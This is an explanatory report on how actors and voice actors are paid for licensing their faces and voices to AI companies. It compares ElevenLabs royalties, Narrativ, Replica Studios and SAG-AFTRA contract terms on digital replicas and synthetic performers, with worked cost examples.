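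Using a real person's face used to save on production, because a photograph helped the software keep a character consistent between episodes and stopped characters from all looking alike. Li (2026) reports in *Rent your face for AI dramas?* that better image models have reduced the need for such photographs. Sanxing, a company that makes AI microdramas, generates a face repeatedly and adds imperfections until it has one that viewers will remember. Yan thinks producers will still want distinctive people, such as the elderly.

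The legal safety of a licensed face may be worth more, because generated faces sometimes resemble real people. In March a blogger who posts in hanfu, traditional Chinese dress, found that a producer had based a villain on his photographs. Hongguo, the dominant microdrama app, pulled the series and barred the producer from uploading new ones for 15 days. Hongguo told reporters that it had since reviewed 15,000 works and acted against 670. If a producer who generates every face runs a 1% risk of losing a 200,000-yuan series because one of them resembles a real person, licensing the ten main faces would remove an expected loss of 2,000 yuan. That is 200 yuan a face, the same as the bulk price. The 1% is a guess, and it could rise. *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's broadcasting regulator promised in November to take a harder line on unauthorised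 likenesses.

The fees are too small to deter producers. A thousand yuan is half a percent of the cost of a 200,000-yuan series. If a real but unknown face added even that much to a series' earnings, far more than ten of ActID's users should have found a buyer. Producers probably expect such a face to add almost nothing, and licensing one also involves paperwork and a 24-hour wait.

Hongguo's payments don't encourage producers to license faces either. It guarantees producers around 300,000 yuan for a series with real actors and 100,000 yuan for an AI one. A series with licensed faces presumably counts as AI, so its producer gets no extra money for having paid the people whose faces it uses.

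An avatar library differs from other buyers because one licence serves all its customers. Synthesia had more than 65,000 customers in 2025, so Yeates's fee would come to about seven cents each. If those customers even slightly preferred real people, that would justify a fee many times larger. In April 2025 Alexandru Voica, Synthesia's head of corporate affairs, called a real person's expressiveness "still superior to anything AI can generate right now". His company has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells replicas of real people, and video generators have improved a great deal since. Even if he is still right, the actors gain little from the library's ability to justify a higher fee, because they are as easy to replace as the unknown actor in the mattress example.

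If libraries replace those actors with invented presenters, customers may see no change in price, since they pay by subscription. The library would save the filming costs and the actor's fee, and would get no removal requests from actors. For a company of Synthesia's size, the saving on each actor is so small that avoiding complaints may matter more.

### Whether to sign

The best argument for signing is that the work takes little effort and the loss may be small. Liu tells newcomers to "sell first, earn first", because somebody who gets few roles has few to lose and prices will fall as more faces reach the market. People outside the profession have even less at stake. NDTV describes Liri, a 23-year-old student who waited tables in Tel Aviv while a startup used her face to sell cars and conduct job interviews in Germany. For a waitress, $1,000 for half a day is good pay, provided the contract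 is short and the scripts are innocuous.

Liu also argues, more hopefully, that the AI version of an actor might become famous and bring in advertisements and roles. But a licence is a poor way into acting, because the actor performs no scenes and works with no director, and so has nothing to show at the next audition. Wang Jinlin has a better reason for joining. She hopes that having her portrait on file will flag unauthorised copies, which would be useful if producers and apps checked the file.

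Live-action microdrama shoots in China fell 67% in a year, and background actors' bookings at the Hengdian studios fell 37%, according to The Standard. Opponents of these licences often point to such losses, though the economist Song Qinghui puts more of the blame on a general slump in film and television. Whatever the cause, the losses give an individual actor little reason to refuse a licence, because the producer can license somebody else or invent a face.

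The stronger objection is to how much the person gives up and for how long. Li Yunkai, an intellectual property lawyer quoted by Li, warns that a single authorisation can cover several productions, the training of AI models and resale to third parties. Withdrawing consent later may achieve little if a model has already been trained on the face. Xing Tang, an extra at Hengdian who wants to act, asks what leverage she would have left once producers held her face for almost nothing. If a successful actor would lose 100,000 yuan in fees by having sold her face for ever, the bulk deal's 200 yuan is too little for anyone with more than a one in 500 chance of reaching that point. Xing would be right to refuse that deal, but a one-project licence for 1,500 yuan with the roles written down might suit her.

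The Standard reports that some crews now cast only actors who sign over their likeness, so an actor who refuses the licence also loses the filmed role.

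## What voice actors earn from licensed voice clones

An avatar library typically pays an actor one fee, however often its customers use the avatar. ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI speech, pays the owner of a cloned voice each time a paying customer uses the voice. That should suit actors who resent a flat fee, but their income depends on the rate, who can change it, and how many other owners compete for the same customers.

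### How software copies a voice

Speech software learns to read text aloud from recordings of many people. To copy one person, it also needs the particulars of their voice, such as pitch, accent and timing. A quick clone takes these from a short sample, and further training on a long recording produces a better one. ElevenLabs' documentation page *Voices* gives the sample for a quick clone as less than two minutes. A few seconds can be enough, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame*.

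Voice owners can sell only the better kind of clone through ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' *What are Voice Actor Payouts?* recommends around two hours of clean recordings for it. The owner then reads a prompt aloud within a time limit to show that the voice is theirs, and the training usually takes a few hours.

*Voice actors face a reckoning in the age of AI* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how the actor Andy Magee recorded lines for Replica Studios, an Australian company that supplied voices for video games. He recorded about 7,000 words for each of a character's moods, such as happy, sad or in the middle of a battle, and a whole character took several hours of audio.

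Cheap substitutes reached voice actors about two years before they reached screen actors. In February 2023 Simon Patrick, who was publishing his daughter's first novel, fed its 70,000 words into a test version of ElevenLabs' software, 5,000 characters at a time. His daughter cried when she heard the first paragraph because it sounded the way she had imagined it. The Kalshi commercial with its invented cast appeared in 2025. Synthetic speech avoids problems that synthetic video has, such as malformed hands and backgrounds that change between shots. Buyers were also used to hiring unseen narrators, so they could replace one without changing the rest of the production.

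### Payment by the character

Customers of ElevenLabs' Voice Library choose a clone and type the text they want it to speak. According to a 2025 ElevenLabs guide, the clone's owner earned about $0.03 per 1,000 characters by default. A ten-minute script of about 9,000 characters therefore earned $0.27. Making the clone required a subscription costing $22 a month, and the owner needed about 13 and a half hours of generated speech to earn back one month's fee.

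Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2024), voice owners could ask for up to $0.20 per 1,000 characters, nearly seven times the default rate. Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), the company now calculates the payment from factors it chooses, including how much each customer pays and how much notice the owner will give before withdrawing the voice. Owners get nothing when free users generate speech. If a business uses the voice for a conversational AI agent, the owner gets at most $0.01 a minute, or $4.80 a day for a telephone line that is busy for eight hours.

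An owner can withdraw a voice at any time, but customers who have already used it can keep using it for the notice period. The owner can set this period at anything from 30 days to two years, or choose not to have one. ElevenLabs pays more for a longer period and does not let the owner shorten it afterwards. In 2024 an owner could leave early by paying for the company's lost revenue, but the 2026 terms do not include that option. Owners can turn on a filter for prohibited subjects, but ElevenLabs does not guarantee that it works. Someone in the position of Simon Lee, whose avatar was used to sell lemon balm tea for weight loss, might have to wait two years for customers to lose access to the voice, and recordings they had already made would stay in use.

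ElevenLabs began paying voice owners in February 2024, according to its post *We crossed $1M in Voice Library Payouts*. Owners had earned $11 million by November 2025, and six months later ElevenLabs reported more than $22 million in payouts and over 10,400 people earning. That averages about $2,100 per person since the start, and about $176 per person a month over the last six months.

A few owners earn far more than that. Patrick makes a full-time living from a clone called Christopher, and his daughter earned enough from hers to quit her day job. Jessica Anne Bogart, who has voiced characters in animated series, has earned more from the library than from the previous five years of acting. ElevenLabs published these stories to attract more voices, so they are unlikely to be typical. If 100 people had earned $40,000 each in the last six months, the other 10,300 would have averaged about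 $113 a month. Owners also have to pay for a subscription, because ElevenLabs does not pay those who let theirs lapse.

### Payment by the commercial and by the session

Narrativ, an online marketplace for cloned voices in audio advertisements, gives the actor much more control. It reached an agreement with SAG-AFTRA in August 2024. According to Reuters' *Hollywood union strikes deal for advertisers to replicate actors' voices with AI*, the actor sets the price, which must be at least the union minimum for an audio commercial. SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains that an advertiser must name the product and send the script, and the actor can then accept, refuse or ask for more money. Under SAG-AFTRA's *Addendum to the 2022 Audio Commercials Contract* (2024), Narrativ must delete the clone and the recordings used to make it when the actor leaves.

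Erin Fritch, who co-chairs the union committee responsible for commercials, said that members would be "compensated in the same way as if they did the job in-person". That is good for the actor, but it saves the advertiser little beyond studio time and scheduling. An invented voice also saves those, and no actor can turn down the script. An advertiser who does not care whose voice it uses has little reason to go to Narrativ, unless it has signed a union contract or thinks that a licence makes a dispute less likely.

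The Narrativ addendum was due to expire on 31 March 2025, with renewal talks to follow. That June, SiriusXM Media (2025), which sells audio advertising, announced that its customers would soon be able to use Narrativ's voices. It described the platform as endorsed by SAG-AFTRA, so the union had presumably not withdrawn its support. Narrativ does not appear to have published how much it has paid out, or to how many people.

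Replica Studios reached its own agreement with SAG-AFTRA, announced in January 2024 at the CES technology trade show. It let game studios license clones of union members' voices, with pay based on session rates. Replica licensed characters for limited periods, and actors could refuse to let it use their voices indefinitely. Magee found that the work led to ordinary acting jobs, including a part in the game *Godsworn*.

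| | ElevenLabs | Narrativ | Replica Studios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the owner | About $0.03 per 1,000 characters in 2025 | A fee for each commercial | Session rates |
| Who sets it | ElevenLabs | The actor, above a union minimum | The union contract sets a minimum |
| Withdrawal | At any time, after up to two years' notice | At any time, and Narrativ deletes the clone | The actor can refuse perpetual use |
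| Total payouts | Over $22 million, with over 10,400 people earning | No published total | No published total |
| Position by 2026 | Growing | Last known deal in June 2025 | Closed on 30 June 2025 |

MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down* reports that Replica struggled to raise money and could not make a profit in a competitive market. That does not prove that union pay was the problem. ElevenLabs had raised more than $550 million by May 2026, when Bloomberg's *Jamie Foxx, Squid Game Creator Invest in AI Startup ElevenLabs* (2026) put its valuation at $11 billion. A small company would have had trouble competing with ElevenLabs, whatever it paid voice actors.

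The union is stricter about audiobooks. SAG-AFTRA's *Attention All Members Who Do Audiobook Narration Work* forbids members to make deals with companies that want to clone their voices for audiobooks without a union contract. Non-members can still offer clones of their voices. For example, the clones of Patrick, an audiobook producer, and his daughter, a novelist, are both popular.

### What ten minutes of speech pays

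*AI“偷”走我的声音* (赖 and 张, 2026) reports that Shen Anyu, a Chinese narrator of film commentaries and popular science videos, started on two or three yuan per 100 Chinese characters and worked up to about ten. At that rate, ten minutes of narration, roughly 2,700 characters, would have paid him 270 yuan, or about $40. At $0.27 per ten-minute script, a clone's owner would need about 150 scripts to earn as much.

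The gap between clone royalties and narration fees is wider for audiobooks. A 70,000-word novel has about 400,000 characters and lasts around seven and a half hours. At the default rate, the clone's owner earns $12, or perhaps $24 if the author generates every passage twice, since ElevenLabs pays for every character generated, including those the author discards. ElevenLabs puts the author's whole bill at under $100, compared with $3,000 or more for conventional production. Some of the $3,000 pays for editing and studio time. If half of it went to the narrator, 125 authors would each have to generate a novel once with the clone for its owner to earn the same $1,500.

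A popular clone can still be a good deal for its owner, who does no extra work for those 125 novels. The effect on voice actors as a group depends on how many customers would otherwise have hired someone. If more than about one script in 150 replaced a recording at Shen's rate, voice actors would lose more in fees than they gained in payments. Many scripts replace nothing. Patrick's family, for example, could not afford $3,000, so no narrator lost that job. But one in 150 is a very low threshold, and the true share is probably higher.

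### Evidence of lost work

In an American survey from early 2026, 21% of voice actors said they had knowingly lost work to AI voices, according to *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs* (2026), a press release from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA). The release describes a six percent increase on 2025, which probably means six percentage points, since its headline seems to give the older figure. The question was about work already lost, which makes it better evidence than a question about the future.

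The sample is the main weakness. NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2026) collected its 1,379 responses through social media posts, Facebook groups for voice actors and the association's own list of about 4,000 contacts. People who had lost a client had more reason to reply. Asked how they had found out, some said the client had told them a synthetic voice was replacing them, which is good evidence. Others knew only that the work had stopped, which can happen for many reasons. But the 21% also leaves out the many actors who never learn why a job went to someone else.

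Shen's is only one case, but it is unusually direct evidence about narration, because customers were using a copy of his voice in place of his own. In November 2023 a friend sent him a video with narration he had not recorded, in a voice with his rhythm, pauses and habits of pronunciation. More followed on well-known accounts, and his orders and income fell sharply, though the newspaper does not say how many orders he lost. His parents, hearing him everywhere, assumed that he was doing well.

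Lisa Ristau, who founded the agency Impressive Talent in 2017 and has since closed it, gave Campaigns & Elections a similar account of advertising. She said clients were switching to AI voices, especially for demos, the rough versions that advertisers make before the finished commercial. Demos matter because the actor who records one sometimes gets the final job. Ristau calls AI "a big factor" but also blames falling rates, late payments and productions moving abroad, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to the closure.

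Radio advertisers have little reason to fear that listeners will notice an AI voiceover. In a blind test reported by Coats (2026) in *Study*, 1,326 weekly radio listeners rated AI and human voiceovers almost the same. Their reactions differed only when they learned which voiceovers were AI. Even in New York, radio advertisers do not have to disclose that a voiceover is AI.

The evidence on dubbing and animation is about contracts and copying more than lost jobs. Knapp (2026), in *UK Agents and Actors Rally Against AI Clauses in Contracts*, reports that more than 900 people in Britain signed a letter against AI clauses in the contracts of child voice actors. In March 2026 a well-known Chinese dubbing studio and its actors publicly protested against unauthorised voice cloning. Producers evidently want the right to use AI voices, and some people are already copying actors' voices, but neither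 protest shows how many roles actors have lost.

Other surveys mostly record worry. *State of the Industry Report 2024* (2025), a British trade survey from December 2024, found widespread concern about falling revenue, driven by economic pressure as well as AI. A count of voice jobs before and after cheap clones arrived, like Goldberg and Lam's count of stock pictures, would be more conclusive than any of these surveys.

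### Real voices and invented ones

ElevenLabs' customers can create a new voice instead of using a real person's. They type a description, with an age, an accent and a tone, and the software generates three voices to choose from.

ElevenLabs' voice library began with invented voices, and the launch announcement, *Introducing*, invited users to create and share them. The current rules, in ElevenLabs' *Voice Library*, allow only clones of real people whom the company has verified, and anyone who tries to share an invented voice risks suspension. The library's popularity rankings therefore cannot show whether customers prefer cloned or invented voices, and ElevenLabs does not seem to publish how much speech customers generate with invented ones.

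Indirect evidence suggests that voices based on real people work better than invented ones. Customers who could have invented a voice used clones often enough to earn the voices' owners $11 million in six months. The company is also replacing its default voices at the end of 2026 with what it calls Infinity voices, which it builds from licensed recordings. It would have little reason to license recordings if invented voices worked as well.

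That may reflect the quality of the software more than a fondness for real people. ElevenLabs' documentation warns that invented voices may be less expressive with its latest model than with earlier ones. Listening to a few finished voices is also easier than describing a new one. If either explanation is right, the owners' advantage could disappear as the software improves, much as comic artists lost some of theirs.

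Infinity voices could take customers from the library sooner than that. Their owners cannot withdraw them, which suits a business that wants to use the same voice for years. For its default voices, ElevenLabs offered actors an up-front fee for three to eleven hours in a studio. If it pays for Infinity voices in the same way, the owner of a library voice loses income when a customer switches to one, and the actor who recorded the Infinity voice may earn nothing extra.

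### Whether a distinctive voice lasts

In 2025 ElevenLabs told owners of voices with rare qualities, such as an unusual accent, that they could ask for up to $0.20 per 1,000 characters. That offers a little support for the hope voice actors sometimes have that software will replace pleasant voices but not distinctive ones. However, owners of any voice with the company's badge for recording quality could ask for the same rate, and new owners can no longer set a rate at all.

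Most of the successful voices in ElevenLabs' own account are ordinary. Patrick's is a popular British male voice. Brad Barlow, an Idaho radio host with 20 voices in the library, does best with a documentary narrator he wanted to sound like someone you could spend time with. Pleasant voices suit more scripts, and they can also keep customers, since an author who has used one narrator for three books in a series is unlikely to change for the fourth.

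Unusual voices are easy to invent. ElevenLabs recommends its invented voices for characters in games and animation, where listeners have no fixed idea of how a goblin, for example, should sound. The library also makes voice owners easy to replace. A customer can upload a recording and get a list of similar voices, and when an owner withdraws a voice, ElevenLabs recommends similar ones to the people who were using it. Its naming rules exclude public figures and suggest labels such as "Nelson - Scary villain", so customers are mostly looking for a type of voice.

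Bogart is an exception. She joined under her own name, and some customers who found her through the library later booked her for in-person sessions. They wanted her specifically, so a similar voice would not have been enough. Celebrities can sell their voices on very different terms for the same reason.

Being recognisable to a few people is much less useful. Shen's friend and parents knew his voice at once, but the audience for a film commentary did not, and he has found it hard to prove that a clone copies his voice. His lawyer, Ren Xiangyu, says the hard part is showing how someone obtained the recordings and used them to train a model. Lehrman and Sage, the actors who sued Lovo, could at least point to their dealings with its representatives on Fiverr.

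A platform offered Shen a single payment for the right to use an AI version of his voice. He considered it, but his wife objected that he would have no way to recover, because countless copies of his voice would then compete with him for jobs. Refusing the money will protect his income only if he can also stop the unlicensed copies already being made, and he has decided to sue over a platform that offers a voice very like his.

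## How union contracts price digital replicas and invented performers

Shen Anyu had to bargain alone, and customers could get a copy of his voice regardless of what he decided. A union can at least stop its members from undercutting one another. SAG-AFTRA now has AI terms in its separate contracts with advertisers, video game publishers, and film and television studios. In the table, "scale" means the minimum pay that a union contract sets.

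| | Commercials | Video games | Film and television |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2025 to March 2028 | Until October 2028 | July 2026 to June 2030 |
| Consent to a replica | In writing, for a described use, the same advertiser and the same product line | In writing, and usually again for each new game | Required for new performances, and for dubbing from July 2027 |
| Minimum pay for a replica | 1.5 session fees for each commercial, plus use fees | One session fee per 300 generated lines, or 7.5 times scale for live conversation | A day performer's rate plus residuals, if the producer did not make the replica |
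| Use during a strike | Consent lapses | Consent lapses, except for live conversation already in a game | Not allowed where the performer could refuse the work |
| Synthetic performers | Not mainly to save money, and the producer pays the benefit funds | No charge that the main legal summaries mention | Only for "significant additional value", with notice, bargaining and arbitration |

The strike terms protect the union's bargaining power, because a studio that could keep producing with replicas during a strike would have little reason to settle. The contracts differ most on synthetic performers, the issue that matters most to little-known actors.

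### What a replica earns in a commercial

Suppose the mattress company filmed an actor last spring and now wants to make a second commercial with a digital replica. Under the SAG-AFTRA contract, the company has to describe the new commercial in reasonable detail and get the actor's written consent, normally 48 hours before it creates or uses the replica. The actor can agree in advance to later commercials, but only for the same advertiser and product line, and only if production starts within the two years that the company has the right to run the original. The actor must explicitly agree to anything that could offend a reasonable person. Under these terms, Adam Coy would have been told beforehand that his avatar would warn of disasters from the future.

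The session fee for a principal performer on camera has been $855.20 since April 2026 (SAG-AFTRA, 2026). For each commercial it makes with the replica, the company owes at least 1.5 session fees, or $1,282.80, plus the same use fees a filmed actor would earn. It may also owe holding fees, which an advertiser pays every 13 weeks to keep the actor out of competitors' commercials.

The company can count one session fee toward the use fees, according to *Joint Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Regarding the 2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025), from the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies. On a long campaign, the actor therefore earns half a session fee more from the replica than from a day of filming. An avatar library pays far less. Connor Yeates got about €1,530 a year for any number of Synthesia videos.

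Translating a commercial triggers the same payments. If a company uses software to make an English-speaking actor deliver the script in Spanish, in the actor's own voice, it owes another 1.5 session fees and another set of use fees for the Spanish commercial.

The company must delete an actor's replica within 90 days of losing the right to run the last commercial made with it, unless the actor agrees to let the company keep the file for up to 24 months at a time. The company pays nothing to keep the file, but the actor stays free to work for its competitors.

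### What it costs to invent the sleeper

The contract forbids producers to use a synthetic performer "primarily or materially for reasons of economy". A producer who uses one for another reason must still pay the union's health and pension funds. If at least one human principal appears on camera, the producer pays the funds 1.5 session fees, the benefit contributions due on those fees, and the contributions that would have been due on a human performer's use and holding fees.

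The mattress company's original script has only one character, so suppose the company adds a salesman who tucks the sleeper in. It films the salesman, who costs the same however it casts the sleeper. The table shows what the company would then owe for the sleeper's role, including benefit contributions of 19.95%, the rate for advertisers the JPC represents. It leaves out the cost of filming or generating the video. "Online" includes paid advertising on YouTube.

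| Who plays the sleeper | Four weeks online | One year online | One year on streaming services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed actor | $1,026 | $4,568 | $11,995 |
| Replica | $1,539 | $5,081 | $12,508 |
| Synthetic performer | $1,695 | $2,298 | $3,534 |

The use fee for a year on streaming services is $10,000. I assume the company counts a filmed actor's session and holding fees toward it, so the actor earns $10,000 and the funds receive $1,995 in contributions. A replica adds $427.60, the half session fee that the company cannot count toward the use fee, plus contributions on that amount. For a synthetic performer, the company pays $1,282.80, $256 in contributions on that sum, and the $1,995 in contributions that a human's use fee would have generated.

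Under the JPC's guide, the company does not also have to pay the funds the whole $10,000, although SAG-AFTRA's summary of the contract could be read as requiring it. With the full use fee included, the synthetic performer would cost more than the replica in all three columns.

The current charge makes the replica cheaper only on short campaigns. The producer pays 1.5 session fees either way, but only a fifth of the use fee for a synthetic performer. The synthetic performer becomes cheaper once the use fee passes about $1,026, which is between the fees for a four-week online run ($784) and a thirteen-week one ($1,243).

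The charge raises the fee ceiling by the same amount. If the audience does not care who the sleeper is, and a licence also removes $300 of legal risk, the company would pay at most $1,995 for the replica for four weeks online, which covers the $1,539 minimum. For a year on streaming services, it would pay at most $3,834, which is below the $12,508 minimum.

On long campaigns, then, the actor depends on the ban on inventing performers to save money. A producer who breaks it owes the benefit funds what a human would have earned in session, holding and use fees, about $10,000 here. Even if the company owed that on top of the $3,534, the replica would be cheaper only if the company thought its chance of losing was above 90%. The company could also give the union another reason for inventing the sleeper, such as wanting someone who floats up to the ceiling. Still, an advertiser that expects to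 hire union actors for years may not want to be caught breaking the contract, whatever it would owe.

The original one-person script has no fixed price. If a commercial has no human principal on camera, the producer and the union must bargain in good faith over the payment, and the JPC tells producers to be ready to explain why they are not hiring anyone. A signatory that wanted a wholly invented cast, like the one in the Kalshi commercial, would have to go through this bargaining.

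Inventing a crowd costs less because a producer that has paid 45 human extras can fill the rest of a stadium with synthetic ones and owe the funds nothing. Performances by replicas do not count toward the 45.

If a producer creates an invented performer by prompting a generator with an identified performer's name, photograph or recording, the contract requires the producer to get that person's consent and pay them at least one session fee. The fee is owed even if nobody recognises the performer in the result, in which case publicity law would probably give them no claim. The contract pays nothing to an actor whose picture was only one of millions in the training data.

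### Paying by the line in video games

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, and AI was the main obstacle to a settlement. The union suspended the strike in June 2025, and in July its members ratified a new agreement negotiated with publishers such as Electronic Arts and Activision.

Under the video game agreement, a performer earns one session fee for every 300 lines, of about ten words each, generated with their cloned voice, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025). An actor whose voice is used for a shopkeeper character with 1,500 generated lines would earn five session fees. At ElevenLabs' default rate in 2025, the owner of a cloned voice would get about 50 cents for 3,000 words, the amount for which a game actor earns one session fee.

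A publisher can also put the clone in a character that makes up its answers as players talk to it, for a minimum of 7.5 times scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*. That equals the payment for 2,250 lines generated in advance. If a million players each heard 50 lines, those 50 million lines would cost more than 166,000 session fees at the ordinary rate. No publisher would pay that, so some kind of flat fee is probably unavoidable. But it means the actor's pay does not rise with use, as is also true for the people in an avatar library.

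The consent rules are stricter than the pay rules. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's note on the full text, explains that employers generally cannot ask a performer to approve replicas for future games when they first hire them. They have to ask later, when the performer is not worried about losing the original job. Slator reports an exception for franchises. Employers must also tell the performer whether the part involves material such as sexual content or racial slurs. Within 90 days of release, the publisher has to report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

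Actors need the report because they cannot count generated lines by playing the game. Shen, by comparison, learned about the copies of his voice from a friend.

A strike ends consent for most digital replicas, but not for those already talking live with players. Without this exception, publishers would have to silence characters in games people had bought. The exception also means that the replicas publishers can keep using during a strike are the ones that can produce unlimited new dialogue.

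The larger gap concerns replicas made from other material, such as a podcast interview, or by typing a performer's name into a generator. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) calls these independently created digital replicas. Except for live conversation, the two sides negotiate the price with no minimum, so performers can undercut each other. If a licensing platform supplies the replica with the performer's authorisation, the publisher does not need to ask the performer again. Davis+Gilbert expects more producers to use AI tools because of the potential savings.

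The protection also appears to end when nobody could objectively identify the performer in the result. In that case, an advertiser who used an actor's name as a prompt would still owe a session fee, but a game publisher apparently owes nothing. The two law firms and Slator also don't mention any payment for a voice invented from a description. A publisher who needs a goblin's voice can therefore choose between a union clone, at a session fee per 300 lines, and an invented voice at no charge. Performers are safer where players already know the character's voice, as in the fifth game of a series.

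### What a film studio has to show

The film and television contract covers the studios and streamers that bargain through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). It distinguishes replicas a studio makes of an actor it has employed from replicas that already exist, such as one the actor had made independently.

Studios already needed an actor's consent to use a pre-existing replica and had to pay benefit contributions, but the actor's fee was negotiable. The new contract sets a day performer's rate as the minimum, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The actor also receives residuals if a live performance of the same part would have earned them. An unknown actor can therefore no longer win a part by offering a replica for almost nothing.

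The minimum could still be low for a large part. The summary does not specify whether the studio owes one day's pay in total or a day's pay for each day the part would have taken to film. If it owes one day's pay in total, the studio could use a replica in a role that would have taken a live actor a week to film, for less than a third of the weekly minimum. Residuals would make up some of the difference if the film sold well.

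Studios no longer need to scan an actor to make a replica, because they can build one from ordinary footage. The contract now makes clear that replicas made this way have the same protection as those made from scans. Studios can use a replica to dub an actor's performance into another language without the actor's consent until July 2027, when they will need consent for films they start from then on.

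The previous contract required only notice and bargaining for synthetic performers, and DLA Piper (2023) described it as leaving a key area unaddressed. Under the 2026 contract, producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. They must show that it does so compared with both a live actor and a digital replica.

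A studio making a thriller might argue that an invented woman adds value in a scene where she falls from a burning tower, because no stunt performer could survive it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the union would then ask why the studio couldn't use a replica of a union member. A replica could also perform the fall. If replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same things, as Crabtree-Ireland believes, very few scenes should pass the added-value test, though one with a character who is meant to be artificial might.

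The studio has to notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule, and Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. If the two sides cannot agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human would have been paid.

The possibility of damages above the lost pay gives studios a stronger reason to follow the rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that a replica would cost a studio $60,000 in pay and residuals, a synthetic performer would cost nothing, and the studio thinks it has a 40% chance of losing an arbitration. If damages stopped at the lost pay, the expected cost of using the synthetic performer would be $24,000, less than half the cost of the replica. An award of $150,000 would make the two equal. In commercials, the penalty is only the human's pay, so an advertiser risks less than a studio by breaking the rule.

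### Why film has no "Tilly Tax"

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a fixed charge for synthetic performers. A production that used one would pay a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. The charge became known as the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress.

Two studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter. The studios regarded synthetic performers as hypothetical and did not want to write contract terms for technology they had not yet used. The same reluctance had helped cause the 2023 strike. Their argument has some merit, since a price fixed in 2026 might look absurd in 2030. But delay also suited the studios, because a price is easiest to agree on before anyone has built a production around avoiding it.

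The tax would have done more for actors than the version in commercials does. For the mattress company's year of streaming, a charge equal to the sleeper's full pay and contributions would be $11,995, within about $500 of the cost of a replica. A modest audience preference for a real person, or a small legal risk, would then tip the choice toward a real person.

SAG-AFTRA argues that uncertainty about arbitration can deter studios just as well. A studio that invents a performer also has to leave a month in its shooting schedule for the process. Entertainment lawyer Ivy Kagen Bierman also thinks the process lets the two sides settle the rules on real projects as the technology develops.

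But the uncertainty affects the union too. The contract does not define "significant additional value", and a studio could argue that the money it saved on a minor role paid for a better battle scene. If an arbitrator accepted that argument once, other studios would have much less to fear. The union cannot renegotiate the clause until June 2030. According to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026), the studios proposed the four-year term, one year longer than usual, and the union agreed once they had made it worthwhile.

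No arbitration over the clause appears to have become public in the five months since the contract took effect, and no studio seems to have announced using a synthetic performer under it. That fits both Crabtree-Ireland's account of deterrence and the studios' statement that they had no immediate use for synthetic performers. Bargaining is also private, so a studio could have asked to use one and backed down without it becoming public.

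Members ratified the contract with over 91% approval on a turnout of 19.25% (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*). They have since approved new TV animation contracts, in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*), which expand the protections on AI (Lang, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). In November, the union reached a tentative new contract with Netflix, which has had its own contract with the union since 2019 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*).

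### How much income the terms protect

The contracts most help an actor whose replica a signatory already wants to use. They keep the price from falling to what the most desperate actor would accept, and they give the actor a say over each new use. In film, they also make a replica an easier choice than an invented performer, because a studio that licenses a replica avoids the month of bargaining and the risk of damages.

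That helps people who sell likeness licences more than it helps actors in general. Under the test, a studio can count a replica as human performance. An actor whose replica appears in five productions may have taken roles from four other people.

The money paid for synthetic performers goes to the funds, and an actor who loses a role may receive none of it. If the mattress company uses an invented sleeper for a year of streaming, the funds receive $3,534, while the actor who would have played the part loses $10,000 in earnings. Members must earn a certain amount to qualify for the health plan, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that this threshold will rise by 1% a year. An actor who loses work to synthetic performers could fall below it and lose health cover while the plan collects money for their use.

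It is hard to see who else should get the money, though, because nobody can say which of a thousand actors would have played the sleeper. The charge deters equally well whoever receives it, so the better criticism is that it is too small on long campaigns.

The studios' duty to the union is weaker when they license recordings for training. If they are paid to license film and television performances to an outside company that trains a publicly available generator, they have to notify the union and meet with it if it asks. According to the agents' summary, the meeting would cover "remuneration, if any". These performances could therefore help to improve the synthetic performers that the rest of the contract is meant to keep out. In commercials, a producer needs the union's consent to use members' work for training.

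A producer that has not signed a contract owes none of these charges. The commercials agreement covers advertisers and agencies that have authorised the JPC to act for them, and others that sign individually (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). Its ban on using "digital doubles" to evade the contract applies only to companies already bound by it. According to the JPC's guide, the terms on synthetic performers also do not apply to a commercial outside the contract's scope.

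High minimums could push more work to companies that have not signed the union contract. A filmed union actor costs almost $12,000 for a year on streaming services, while EMARKETER puts ordinary non-union pay for a commercial at $300 to $1,000. Most of that gap comes from use fees that the union has charged for years. The AI terms add at most $3,534 for the sleeper, so they are unlikely to be the main reason an advertiser leaves. They would matter more to an agency that wanted to invent a whole cast without having to justify it to the union. There seem to be no published figures on how much work has moved because of the AI terms.

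The union already offers lower rates for some work that could easily go elsewhere. A company making posts only for social media can film any number in a day for one session fee, plus $128.28 for each post's first 30 days. Ten posts filmed this way cost about $2,138 before benefit contributions. If the usual replica minimum applied to each post, ten made with a replica would cost $12,828 in session fees alone. Filming the actor would therefore be cheaper than using a replica. That helps the actor if the company would otherwise use a replica, but not if it would otherwise use an invented face from a non-union agency.

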